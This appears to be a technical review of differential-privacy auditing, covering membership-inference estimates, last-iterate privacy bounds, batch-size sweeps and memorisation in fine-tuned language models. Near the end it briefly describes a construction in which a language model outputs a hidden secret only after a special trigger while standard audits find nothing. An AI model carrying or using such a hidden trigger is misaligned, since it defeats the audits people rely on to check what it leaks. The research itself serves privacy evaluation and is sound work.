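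Large differences between estimates are more robust. For a blank canary on MNIST at a bound of 10, increasing the total number of models from 400 to 1,000 raised the estimate from 3.71 to 4.01 without the filter and from 0 to 0.09 with it, so the gap between the two training methods changed little, from 3.71 to 3.92.

### Keeping the conventions fixed

Different conventions gave estimates more than four times apart for the same 1,000 MNIST models, so switching conventions partway through a sweep could create a trend by itself. Using one convention throughout prevents this, but two auditors who use different conventions may still find trends with different shapes. These are estimates for ordinary DP-SGD from the full results of Modi and colleagues. "Held out" means that half of the models were used only to choose the threshold.

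| Proven bound | MNIST, direct, none held out | MNIST, Gaussian, held out | MNIST, direct, held out | Purchase, direct, none held out | Purchase, Gaussian, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 2.05 |

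On MNIST, leakage seems to begin at a bound of 4, 8 or 10, depending on the column. Each starting point is where that column's calculation first exceeds its floor, so it doesn't mark a real threshold in the training. On Purchase, the Gaussian estimate rises to 1.33, falls to zero and then rises to 2.05, a pattern no theory of private training would predict. The test half contains only 100 models with the canary and 100 without.

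The full results also include 175 comparisons from the main experiment between DP-SGD and the filtered version of Modi and colleagues, covering five combinations of dataset and model, five proven bounds and seven conventions. The filtered estimate is lower in 62 comparisons and higher in 5, and both estimates are zero in the other 108. The direction is therefore very consistent when the estimates differ, but most of the comparisons are uninformative, and the 62 are not independent because the conventions reuse the same models.

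The largest reversal is on Purchase at a bound of 10. When the auditor set aside a quarter of the models to choose the threshold and assumed a Gaussian curve, the estimate was 0 without the filter and 1.28 with it. When the auditor set aside half of the models, the estimate was 2.05 without the filter and 1.28 with it, so which method looked more private depended on how the auditor divided the models.

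The measure of attack success needs to stay fixed too. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Dagréou and colleagues tested the canaries of Boglioni and colleagues and found almost the same AUC on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (0.76 and 0.75), but true-positive rates of 15% and 6% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### The genomics challenge

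In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, ran a contest that tested attacks at several stated privacy levels on data the attackers had not prepared. Four clients each trained a model to predict the seed-coat colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. Contestants had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. The clients trained once without differential privacy, once with an epsilon of 200 and once with an epsilon of 10.

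de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the top-scoring entry, which combined seven attack models with the target model's loss. Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time.

| Accuracy on the 73 records | No differential privacy | Epsilon 200 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring attack | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
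| Baseline 1 | 26.0% | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| Baseline 2 | 30.1% | 20.5% | 26.0% |

Only the strong attack shows a steady decline. Baseline 1 was at chance from the start, so it could not decline, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that differential privacy made no difference.

The strong attack's results correspond to 39, 28 and 18 correct answers. If we treat these as independent samples, the fall from 39 to 18 is about 3.6 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Each of the two steps is only about 1.8 standard errors, so the data show that leakage fell overall but give little evidence of how much of the fall had happened by an epsilon of 200.

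A second comparison makes the middle point look even less certain. For one client with 13 known members, de Carvalho Bertoli measured true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The combined attack detected 6 members without differential privacy, 4 at an epsilon of 200 and none at 10. A simplified likelihood-ratio attack detected 12 without differential privacy and none at either epsilon. The combined attack's results suggest that an epsilon of 200 removes a third of the leakage, while the likelihood-ratio attack's results suggest that it removes all of it. The likelihood-ratio attack detected more members than the combined attack without noise but fewer at an epsilon of 200, so its efficiency clearly changed. Even the zeros at an epsilon of 10 are weak evidence, because detecting none of 13 members is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 25%.

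The models without differential privacy in the sweep also used a different optimiser and a different kind of normalisation layer, so only the comparison between epsilons of 200 and 10 isolates the privacy setting. In that comparison, the attack's cut-off for naming a client changed from about 0.001 at an epsilon of 200 to 0.025 at 10, because the same rule gave different values on different scores. Holding an attack fixed in a sweep means keeping the rule the same and letting the cut-off change.

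Finally, the models at an epsilon of 10 may have had little to leak. In a separate simulation of the federated training, de Carvalho Bertoli found that models without differential privacy reached about 93% accuracy and those at an epsilon of 200 reached 80% to 85%. At an epsilon of 10, accuracy ended between 16% and 47%, and random guessing among the four colours would give about 25%. If the attacked models were similar, the attacks fell to chance on models that had largely failed to train, so the result is a poor guide to how leakage varies with epsilon among usable models.

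## Using audits to check the shape of a bound

A privacy theorem gives an epsilon for one training run and also implies how epsilon should change if the developer trains for longer, uses smaller batches or adds more noise. An audit whose estimates are several times too low can still test those implications, as long as its attack efficiency stays about the same across these changes. Annamalai and colleagues note that researchers have already used audits to develop intuitions for tighter privacy analyses and to refute conjectures.

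### Turning a theorem into a test

1. Work out what the theorem implies for each training setting: whether epsilon rises or falls, how fast, whether it levels off, and which settings should make no difference.
2. Find a rival theory, and a range of settings over which the two theories imply clearly different curves. If both curves grow with the square root of the number of steps over the whole range, no audit can choose between them.
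3. Vary one setting across that range, and hold the attack, the canary, the number of models and the statistical convention fixed.
4. Run the same audit on a control, meaning a training procedure so simple that the auditor can calculate its leakage exactly.
5. Plot the estimates as confidence intervals, not points, next to each theory's curve. Scale each curve by a constant factor in mu so that it starts at the first estimate.

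The scaling in the last step accounts for a weak attack. If the attack captures a quarter of the signal at every setting, the curve of a correct theory will pass through the intervals once it is rescaled by a single factor.

Step 3 is difficult because settings are linked. A developer who halves the batch size and trains for the same number of epochs (passes over the data) doubles the number of steps. The auditor has to decide whether to hold steps or epochs fixed, and that choice may determine whether the theories agree.

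### What a mismatch can establish

If a valid audit lower bound exceeds the proven bound, then the proof, the code, or an assumption that the theorem makes about the model is wrong. Estimates that stay below the bound but follow a different shape are much weaker evidence of an error. Suppose the bound rises from 8 to 14 over a sweep while the estimates stay at 2. The true epsilon might be flat at 5, or it might rise from 5 to 12 because of leakage that the attack doesn't exploit. The theorem is correct in both cases. The mismatch shows only that the bound may be loose, and looser at one end of the sweep than at the other.

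So these tests rarely show whether a theorem is true. Two valid upper bounds can have different shapes, and a developer may use whichever is smaller. The tests help show which bound the true privacy parameter follows, and therefore where theorists might find a better proof. Modi and colleagues make this argument about their filter, which leaves the proven bound unchanged but brings most audit estimates close to zero. They suggest that if researchers repeatedly fail to find a strong audit against an algorithm in some threat model, theorists have an opportunity to prove a guarantee for that setting.

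### Does longer training leak more if only the final model is public?

The last-iterate setting is the best worked example because several theories of it imply different curves. Composition, the standard method of adding up the privacy loss from every step, gives a bound that grows without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that for one class of problems this is the wrong shape. They assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth, and that training keeps the parameters inside a region of diameter $D$. Up to a constant, and for epsilons up to about 1, their bound is

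$$\varepsilon\;\propto\;\frac{L}{n\sigma}\sqrt{\min\left\{T,\;\frac{Dn}{L\eta}\right\}\log\frac1\delta}.$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of records, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the maximum length of a record's gradient, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient. The bound grows like the composition bound for about $Dn/(L\eta)$ steps and then stops growing.

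The threshold is the number of steps one record would need to push the model across the region. With batches of size $b$, a record enters a given batch with probability $b/n$ and then moves the model by at most $\eta L/b$, so on average it moves the model by at most $\eta L/n$ per step. At that rate, it takes $Dn/(L\eta)$ steps to cross a region of diameter $D$. After that, two training runs on neighbouring datasets can't get any further apart. With 10,000 records, a diameter of 1, gradients of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the threshold is around 20,000 steps, or 200 epochs with batches of 100.

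The proof uses only the last stretch of training. The two runs' models are within $D$ of each other when that stretch begins, however long training has lasted, so the earlier steps don't affect the bound. The remaining privacy loss has two sources. The noisy gradients within the stretch depend on the differing record, and their contribution grows with the length of the stretch. The models also start the stretch in different places, but that difference becomes harder to detect as noise accumulates. Gradient steps on a smooth convex loss with a small enough learning rate never push two models further apart, so they don't undo the noise's masking effect. Balancing the two sources of privacy loss gives the threshold.

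Altschuler and Talwar also proved a matching lower bound. They built two neighbouring datasets for which training is a random walk inside an interval of length $D$, with drift for only one of them. The worst-case leakage itself therefore plateaus, not just the upper bound on it.

An auditor has to extend the sweep well past the threshold. In the example, Altschuler and Talwar's theorem implies the same growth as composition between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, but at 80,000 steps the composition bound is twice as high as the plateau. An auditor can also test the bounds by varying the learning rate. Under the theorem, halving it doubles the threshold and raises the plateau by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the composition bound doesn't depend on the learning rate. If the learning rate decays as $1/\sqrt t$, the theorem implies that growth continues after the threshold, but as the fourth root of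 the number of steps instead of the square root.

#### Beyond convex losses

Neural network losses are not convex. Two nearby models can descend toward different minima, so a small early difference can grow instead of fading. Altschuler and Talwar thought convexity appeared essential to a bound that levels off, and that removing the assumption would take new techniques, if it was possible at all.

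Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, later proved that the privacy loss of DP-SGD on a bounded region levels off even without convexity or smoothness. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, obtained a plateau under similarly weak assumptions, but it comes later in training and is higher than in the convex case.

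Their formula for smooth losses shows why. Without convexity, one gradient step can multiply the distance between two models by up to $c=1+\eta M$, where $M$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The noise from the $k$th step of the final stretch then has a weight of only $c^{-2k}$. With $c=1.1$, the weights add up to less than 5 however long the stretch is, so the noise never provides more masking than about five steps at full weight. In the convex case, $c=1$, so every step has full weight and the masking keeps improving as the stretch gets longer.

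*An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) gives a bound on the plateau that grows with the square of the region's diameter for non-convex losses and linearly for convex ones. A wide region therefore makes the non-convex plateau very high, and ordinary neural network training doesn't confine the parameters to any region. If the plateau lies above the composition bound for every realistic number of steps, no sweep can detect it.

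### The linear-loss heuristic

In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) calculated what the exact epsilon would be if every record's loss were linear in the parameters, and used it as a rough prediction for real networks.

A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so the final model is just the starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. An attacker who knows the other records and their batches can subtract their contribution. Only the canary's direction then matters, and what remains along it is the canary's total push plus the total noise. With the clipping threshold as the unit of length, random batches use the canary a binomial number of times, so the attacker has to tell apart

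$$P=\mathrm{Binomial}(T,q)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T).$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the noise multiplier of DP-SGD. A computer can find the smallest epsilon that fits these two distributions at a given delta. This value is provably exact for linear losses and a heuristic for all others.

The average push is $Tq$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt T$, so if the randomness in the number of uses is small compared with the noise,

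$$\mu\;\approx\;\frac{q\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

This growth has no plateau, because a linear loss produces the same kind of drifting walk as in Altschuler and Talwar's lower bound, but without a boundary to stop it. Abadi and colleagues derived the same growth law from composition for a limited range of settings. If the noise in each step is large, composition and the heuristic nearly agree, and it would be hard to tell them apart with an audit that varied only the number of steps.

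They diverge when each step has little noise. Consider two ways to train for 50 epochs:

- With $q=0.08$, 625 steps and $\sigma=2$, training uses the canary about 50 times, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 50. The final model gives a mu of about 1. Each use shifts the gradient by only half a standard deviation, so an attacker who sees every step gains very little, with a mu of about 1.07.
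- With $q=0.005$, 10,000 steps and $\sigma=0.5$, training again uses the canary about 50 times and the total noise is again 50, so the final model still gives a mu of about 1. But now each use shifts the gradient by two standard deviations. An attacker who sees every step can count the steps on which the gradient moved more than three standard deviations in the canary's direction. The count averages 13.5 without the canary and 21.4 with it, a difference of more than two standard deviations.

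If a developer shrinks the batches but keeps the number of epochs and the total noise the same, the composition bound should rise and the heuristic should stay flat. An audit can test this kind of disagreement.

### The batch-size sweeps

Steinke and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, training 512 models with a canary and 512 without. They held the number of epochs fixed and chose the noise for each batch size so that the heuristic epsilon stayed roughly constant. They then fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 2 on the PersonaChat conversation dataset. Here the canaries were tokens that never occur in the dataset, and the attack measured how much fine-tuning had changed the model's internal vectors for them.

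The last two columns of the table show each theory's predictions, rescaled to start at the first estimate. The rescaling assumes that the attack captures a constant share of mu and that delta is $10^{-5}$.

| Model and batch size | Standard epsilon | Heuristic epsilon | Estimate | Expected from the standard bound's shape | Expected from the heuristic's shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
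| CIFAR-10, 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

The heuristic exceeds the estimate by a factor of about four on CIFAR-10 and three on Gemma 2. But that factor hardly changes within either sweep, whereas the ratio of the standard bound to the estimate grows from 4.7 to 8.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8 to 13 on Gemma 2. CIFAR-10 accuracy also stayed similar (79.5%, 79.9% and 78.2%), and Gemma 2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was almost constant, so failed training at the smaller batch sizes can't explain the flat estimates.

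The published tables include no intervals, so the standard errors here are rough calculations. With 512 models on each side, an estimate near 1.7 has a standard error of about 0.35. On CIFAR-10, the standard bound implies a rise from 1.7 to 2.8, which is only a little over two standard errors of the difference. The CIFAR-10 sweep alone would therefore be weak evidence for choosing between the theories. The Gemma 2 sweep is more convincing, because a rise from 2.1 to 6.0 would exceed three standard errors even with 128 models on each side.

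Developers currently favour very large batches in private training, partly because the standard bound is lower for large batches. Steinke and colleagues conclude that, if the heuristic has the right shape, much of this advantage is an artefact of the privacy accounting.

### Would a weak attack have looked flat anyway?

The estimates from an attack that thresholds the canary's loss depend on how far training has pushed the final model towards fitting the canary, relative to the total noise. The batch-size sweeps held both the push and the noise nearly constant. If the final network also contained subtler traces of individual steps, the attack would probably miss them at every batch size, and its estimates would stay flat even as the leakage rose.

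Steinke and colleagues ran an experiment that works as a control, replacing the training data with artificial gradients. The canary's gradient was a constant vector with the largest norm that clipping allows, and every other gradient was zero. The heuristic is exact for this procedure. The procedure involves no neural network, so they could run it 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without. They tested sampling probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, varying the number of steps and adjusting the noise to keep the standard epsilon fixed.

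The estimates followed the heuristic closely except at small numbers of steps, where they were lower. Steinke and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. With a sampling probability of 0.01 and 10 steps, for example, 90% of the runs with the canary in the training set never sample it, so the estimate depends on the other 10%.

This control rules out the possibility that the results are flat because the statistical method can't detect a change in final-model leakage. The attack on the real models could still miss such a change. The artificial data make the heuristic's assumption true by construction, and the distinguisher reads the canary's coordinate directly, which is much easier than inferring membership from an image's loss. A better control would be a network whose final-model leakage rises as the batches shrink, audited with the same attack as the real models.

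Other results from the same work show how much the attacks may be missing. When Steinke and colleagues inserted a crafted gradient among real CIFAR-10 gradients and looked only at the final model, the estimates were far below the heuristic. Among real training images, a mislabelled image was easier to detect than a crafted gradient, the reverse of the usual ranking when the attacker sees every step. Replacing the other training images with blank ones made the mislabelled image even easier to detect. None of the estimates from these attacks exceeded the heuristic, but those on real training data were well below it, so they didn't test its level severely.

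#### Varying how often training uses the canary

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot ran a different sweep in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, inserting a crafted gradient 250 times over 250, 1,250 or 6,250 steps. Their attacker knows the batches, so only the 250 steps that use the crafted gradient count towards the composed privacy loss, and the proven bound is the same in all three cases.

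The linear-loss calculation implies that mu falls instead. The canary's total push stays the same while the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so mu should drop by a factor of 2.2 when the canary enters every fifth step and by a factor of 5 when it enters every 25th. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot found that their attack weakened as insertions became rarer, and they also attributed this to noise accumulating between insertions.

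They also identified an effect that the proof allows but their attack lacked. A crafted gradient could change the model so that it alters the gradients of all the other records afterwards, and those records could then preserve the evidence. The next question is whether any loss function makes that happen.

### Loss functions that defeat the heuristic

Steinke and colleagues looked for cases in which the true epsilon exceeds their heuristic, starting with mild ones. When the sampling rate is low, the heuristic can fall as the number of steps rises, because an extra step always adds noise but adds signal only if its batch contains the canary. If a regulariser (a term in the loss that doesn't depend on the data) erases the model at every step, the final model reflects only a single step, and its true epsilon can exceed the heuristic epsilon for the full run. Taking the largest heuristic epsilon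 over all step counts up to $T$ fixes this case.

The repair doesn't work in every case. With three steps, a sampling probability of 0.1, a noise multiplier of 1 and a delta of $10^{-6}$, the heuristic gives an epsilon of 2.222, and erasing the model at every step gives 2.182. A regulariser that halves the model at every step gives at least 2.274, which is higher than both. But across a range of settings, Steinke and colleagues found that the epsilon from halving was at most 3% above the repaired heuristic's, and in most settings it was lower.

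The heuristic fails completely on their other constructions. One uses a regulariser that, at every step, moves the value in each coordinate to the next coordinate and multiplies it by a huge number. Later noise is tiny by comparison, so the result of each step can be read separately from the final model. Another construction needs no regulariser. The canary marks a different coordinate each time training uses it. All the other records act as "repeaters", which check the latest coordinate for a mark, rewrite any mark as a large number and cancel the noise in coordinates not yet in use. Over 100,000 runs, an audit of only the final model produced a lower bound that matched the standard analysis.

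Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, independently reached the same conclusion using a model with a single parameter. An attacker who sees every step would calculate a likelihood ratio for each one (how much more probable the step's output is with the canary than without it) and add up the logarithms. Annamalai wrote a loss function that does this calculation during training. At every step, the gradient extracts the latest noisy value from the low digits of the parameter, computes its log-likelihood ratio, adds it to a running total in the high digits and clears the low digits for the next step. The noise is too small to corrupt the high digits. Clipping would normally prevent such large updates, so the construction divides each one among a very large number of records.

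Annamalai tested it on a dataset of 10 billion zeros, with and without one extra record equal to 1, and trained 5,000 models on each version. For proven bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the estimates from the final model matched the bound. Some were slightly above it, which doesn't violate the bound because Annamalai omitted the correction for chance to get the tightest possible figures. One of the tests used settings for which the linear-loss analysis implies a large benefit from hiding the intermediate models, but the error rates showed no such benefit.

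These examples show that any theorem giving a lower epsilon for the last iterate has to assume something about the loss, the parameters or the training settings. Earlier researchers had seen large gaps in final-model audits of ordinary networks and conjectured that the analysis of DP-SGD could improve substantially for non-convex losses in general, which these examples rule out. The plateau theorems for non-convex losses are consistent with this result because they confine the parameters to a bounded region, a restriction that Annamalai's example doesn't have.

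The ratio of batch size to noise may be another usable condition. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot studied a canary used only at the first training step. In up to 24 later steps, the other records' gradients depended on which side of a threshold the parameter lay. With large batches relative to the noise, those gradients can preserve the initial difference indefinitely, and the final model leaks as much as the first one. With small batches, the estimate falls at first and then levels off at a positive value. For convex losses, the leakage from a single early use would fade towards zero as $1/\sqrt T$. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly requires large batches, so hiding the intermediate models could still have some benefit when batches are small.

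None of these loss functions resembles one that a developer would use. Annamalai leaves open whether common losses, such as cross-entropy on a standard network, have some unknown property that guarantees lower leakage from the final model. Steinke and colleagues propose their heuristic as a target for work on that question, with auditors trying to exceed it on realistic models and theorists trying to prove a bound close to it.

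### Checking a bound without an attack

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters*, avoided the problem of attack efficiency by not using an attack. They wanted to know how the width, depth and starting parameters of a network affect its privacy. The standard bound can't answer this, because clipping gives every record the same maximum influence in any network. They analysed noisy training without clipping and measured leakage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between training on one dataset and on its neighbour. For an attacker who sees the whole course of training, they proved that

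$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int_0^T\mathbb E\,\bigl\|\nabla\mathcal L(W_t;D)-\nabla\mathcal L(W_t;D')\bigr\|^2\,dt,$$

where $W_t$ is the model at time $t$ and $\nabla\mathcal L$ is the gradient of the average loss on each dataset. For two unit-variance Gaussians mu apart, the KL divergence is $\mu^2/2$, so linear growth in KL corresponds to square-root growth in mu.

Ye and colleagues predicted the effect of the architecture by bounding the gradient difference for a linearised network, an approximation that is accurate while the parameters stay near their starting values. The bound always rises with width. How it changes with depth depends on the variance of the random starting parameters. For a network with 1,024 units per layer and CIFAR-10 images as input, going from 5 layers to 10 cuts the bound about 19-fold under LeCun initialisation, which uses small variances, and raises it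 about 1.7-fold under He initialisation, which uses larger ones.

They then trained real networks on the car and plane images of CIFAR-10 and used the observed gradient differences to calculate the KL divergence. They averaged over six runs and took the worst case over every record they could remove or add.

| Setting | Bound for linearised networks | Calculated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| More width | Rises | Rises |
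| More depth, He initialisation | Rises | Rises at 20 and 50 epochs |
| More depth, LeCun initialisation | Falls once the network is deep enough | At 20 epochs, rises up to about 8 layers, then falls; at 50 epochs, rises |
| Longer training | Rises linearly | Rises almost linearly for about 10 epochs, then faster |

The depth prediction for LeCun initialisation holds early in training and reverses by 50 epochs. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to linearised networks. The networks tested were not linearised, and the linear approximation gets worse as the parameters move away from their starting values. A separate bound by Ye and colleagues for full networks includes a term that grows exponentially with training time, and it allows for the reversal. But a developer who relied on the linearised bound and made a network deeper to protect privacy would reduce privacy after enough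 training.

The comparison is good evidence for one part of the argument, that gradient differences in real networks vary with width and depth as the bound implies. It doesn't depend on an attacker's skill, so it avoids the main weakness of the batch-size sweeps. But the calculation uses the same KL formula as the bound, so an error in that formula would affect both and go unnoticed. It also applies only to training without clipping and to an attacker who sees every step. An audit would have to find the same reversal between 20 and 50 epochs before a developer could assume that leakage from a released model reverses in the same way.

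## Cases where measured and proven privacy move apart

Two experiments held the proven bound fixed but found large changes in measured privacy. In one, language models trained to the same epsilon memorised very different amounts of their training data. In the other, a change to the training method cut audit estimates to almost zero. A proven bound is only an upper limit on leakage, so it is compatible with both results. Neither result alone is enough to tell whether the true privacy parameter changed.

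### The same epsilon with different memorisation

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 33,508 emails from the energy company Enron, and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For each target epsilon, ranging from 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and used a privacy accountant to set the noise so that every combination had that epsilon. They trained Llama-2-7b with 60 combinations on the original TOFU data and 75 on a version enlarged fourfold with paraphrases.

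They trained each combination with three or four random seeds. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on held-out text. This excluded models that leaked little because they had barely learned.

They used three scores for memorisation:

- **Adversarial compression ratio.** The length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it.
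- **Verbatim memorisation ratio.** The share of ten attempts in which the model, given the start of a secret, completes the rest exactly.
- **Attribute inference ratio.** The share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to a question about it.

None of these is a membership inference attack, because the scores come only from models that trained on the secrets.

At an epsilon of 8, some Llama-2-7b models fine-tuned on the enlarged TOFU data revealed the genres of more than 80% of the authors tested, while others revealed few. The share was 13.5% before fine-tuning. It was 100% after fine-tuning without differential privacy, because Hu and colleagues tested only the 52 authors whose genres those models had memorised.

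Chance explains part of the spread. For the smaller GPT-2 at an epsilon of 8, the compression ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41 across settings and 0.19 across seeds. At an epsilon of 1, both were 0.06, so changing the settings had no more effect than changing the seed. The spread grew with epsilon, model size and the amount of paraphrased data. Hu and colleagues conclude that passing a privacy test at one epsilon can't be used to certify other models at the same or even a lower epsilon, because different settings might make them memorise more.

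These results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one record at a time, because the same information appeared in multiple records. One employee's phone number and email address appeared in 925 of the Enron emails. A TOFU author's genre appeared in an average of 3.65 records, or about 15 after the fourfold enlargement.

The genres were also easy to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out how unpredictable a secret must be for differential privacy to prevent its extraction. With delta at zero, an attacker with $m$ guesses succeeds with probability at most $\tau$ (for any $\tau$ up to one half) if the secret has at least

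$$\varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2\frac{m}{\tau}$$

bits of min-entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess in one try. At an epsilon of 8, keeping the success rate of ten guesses below 10% takes about 18 bits. The 52 authors had only 30 genres between them, which is less than 5 bits. A random ten-digit phone number has 33 bits and would be safe in one record. If it appeared in four records, the requirement would rise to 53 bits. An epsilon of 8 per record was therefore never going to protect secrets like these, and Hu and colleagues say that their subject was the variation at a given epsilon, whatever protection that epsilon provides.

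### Which settings matter

Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the memorisation scores on the logarithms of the three settings. All six coefficients are positive and highly significant:

| Setting | Compression ratio, small GPT-2, epsilon 4 | Attribute inference ratio, Llama-2-7b, epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

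Doubling the number of steps raises the compression ratio by about 0.26, even though the privacy accountant adds noise to compensate. Batch size has the smallest coefficient, so using larger batches with proportionally fewer steps reduces memorisation for the same amount of computation.

The standard advice for private training is to use large batches, high learning rates and many steps, because they improve accuracy at a fixed epsilon. According to the regression, each of these also increases memorisation. A developer who follows this advice may therefore lose some practical privacy without any change in the reported guarantee.

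The number of updates can also distort comparisons between private and ordinary training. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) tests four small language models. Ordinary fine-tuning made about 2,400 updates with batches of 4. A second version, still without differential privacy, made about 300 updates with batches of 32 and stored the model's weights in 4 bits. Exposure, which measures how highly a model ranks a canary among possible alternatives, was on average 2 bits lower in the second version. The paper attributes most of this drop to the smaller number of updates. Switching to DP-SGD lowered exposure only slightly more. Without the second version, the whole reduction would have appeared to come from DP-SGD.

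### Explanations for the variation

Hu and colleagues propose two hypotheses. One is that the final models have different true privacy parameters, all below the same proven bound, and that memorisation varies with those parameters. The other is that models with the same epsilon at one delta can have different epsilons at other deltas.

Their noise calculations let us check part of the first hypothesis. With 180,000 records and batches of 4,096, they found the noise that gives an epsilon of 4 at a delta of $10^{-6}$. The last column uses the linear-loss approximation, $\mu\approx q\sqrt T/\sigma$, for an attacker who sees only the final model.

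| Steps | Noise multiplier | Approximate mu for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 0.71 |

The first hypothesis could explain why more steps increase memorisation, because the final model's mu doubles while the proven bound stays the same. It explains the other findings less well. For the same amount of computation, 1,000 steps with batches of 2,048 give a mu of 0.44, and 500 steps with batches of 4,096 give 0.53. Under this hypothesis, larger batches should leak more, but Hu and colleagues found that they reduced memorisation.

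The learning rate is a bigger problem. It had the largest coefficient, but it has no effect in the linear-loss approximation because it scales the signal and the noise equally. Once Altschuler and Talwar's bound for convex losses levels off, it does depend on the learning rate, but a higher rate lowers the bound.

The second hypothesis has the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues plotted epsilon against delta for the three step counts in the table. The curves cross at the target, and more steps give a lower epsilon at smaller deltas and a higher one at larger deltas. Hu and colleagues found no clear way to tell from the curves which model should memorise more. They do cite two theoretical studies in which attacks on models with the same guarantee became more effective with more steps or a higher sampling rate. The curves don't depend on the learning rate, so they can't explain its effect.

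Third, the learning rate may change memorisation without changing how well an attacker can infer membership. Suppose training raises a secret's log-probability by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If a higher learning rate doubles both numbers, the increase is still two standard deviations, so an attacker who knows the standard deviation detects the secret equally well. But the model becomes about 55 times as likely to produce the secret as before training, instead of 7 times. The secret is therefore easier to extract, because extraction depends on the absolute size of the increase rather than its size relative to the noise.

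Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They repeated the analysis with the most memorised secret instead of the average one, and the main results held. They therefore think the underlying gap is between what differential privacy guarantees and what memorisation scores measure.

Hu and colleagues trained on shuffled batches but calculated epsilon for randomly sampled ones. This common shortcut complicates the comparison because it can understate the privacy loss. They consider it harmless because they calibrated every model the same way, but that reasoning holds only if the error is about the same for every combination of settings, which they did not test.

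### An audit that did not track memorisation

To test the first hypothesis, Hu and colleagues audited the smaller GPT-2 under seven combinations of settings, with four seeds for each. Their canaries ended in tokens that appeared nowhere else in the data. They converted the losses into an epsilon with the one-run method of Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski.

The audit estimates varied between settings but had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with the compression ratio at an epsilon of 8. Their correlation with the loss on held-out text was much stronger, at −0.71, so models that predicted text better tended to give higher estimates. Raising the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 and then to 0.003 increased memorisation both times, but the audit estimate fell at the second increase, when the held-out loss worsened from 2.87 to 3.08.

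Hu and colleagues note that the audit's estimate may be too far below the true parameter to track it, or that memorisation and the true parameter may be unrelated. Seven combinations are also too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation. In addition, the audit tested artificial canaries, while the memorisation scores tested secrets that recurred in the original data.

Che and colleagues prove that loss-based scores can completely fail to indicate whether a secret can be extracted. In one construction, training makes each token of a secret more likely, but makes random decoys just as likely. With four equally likely options at each of 20 positions, an attacker faces about a trillion possible secrets, even though the loss on the real one has fallen. In the other construction, the model produces the secret after a special trigger, but its predictions on the secret document don't change.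 They tested a version of this on language models with billions of parameters. One prompt recovered the text, but standard audits found nothing. Building such a model requires control over its training, so this doesn't explain the results of Hu and colleagues, but it shows that a low loss-based estimate can't rule out extraction.

A better experiment would measure membership inference and extraction on the same secrets. For every combination of settings, the auditor would generate long random strings and toss a coin for each to decide whether to insert it once into the training data. The excluded strings would show how often a model produces a string it has never seen. If detection and extraction rose together, the true leakage would probably be changing while the proven bound stayed fixed. If only extraction rose, the settings would be changing how readily a model repeats a secret, with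 little effect on how detectable the secret is.

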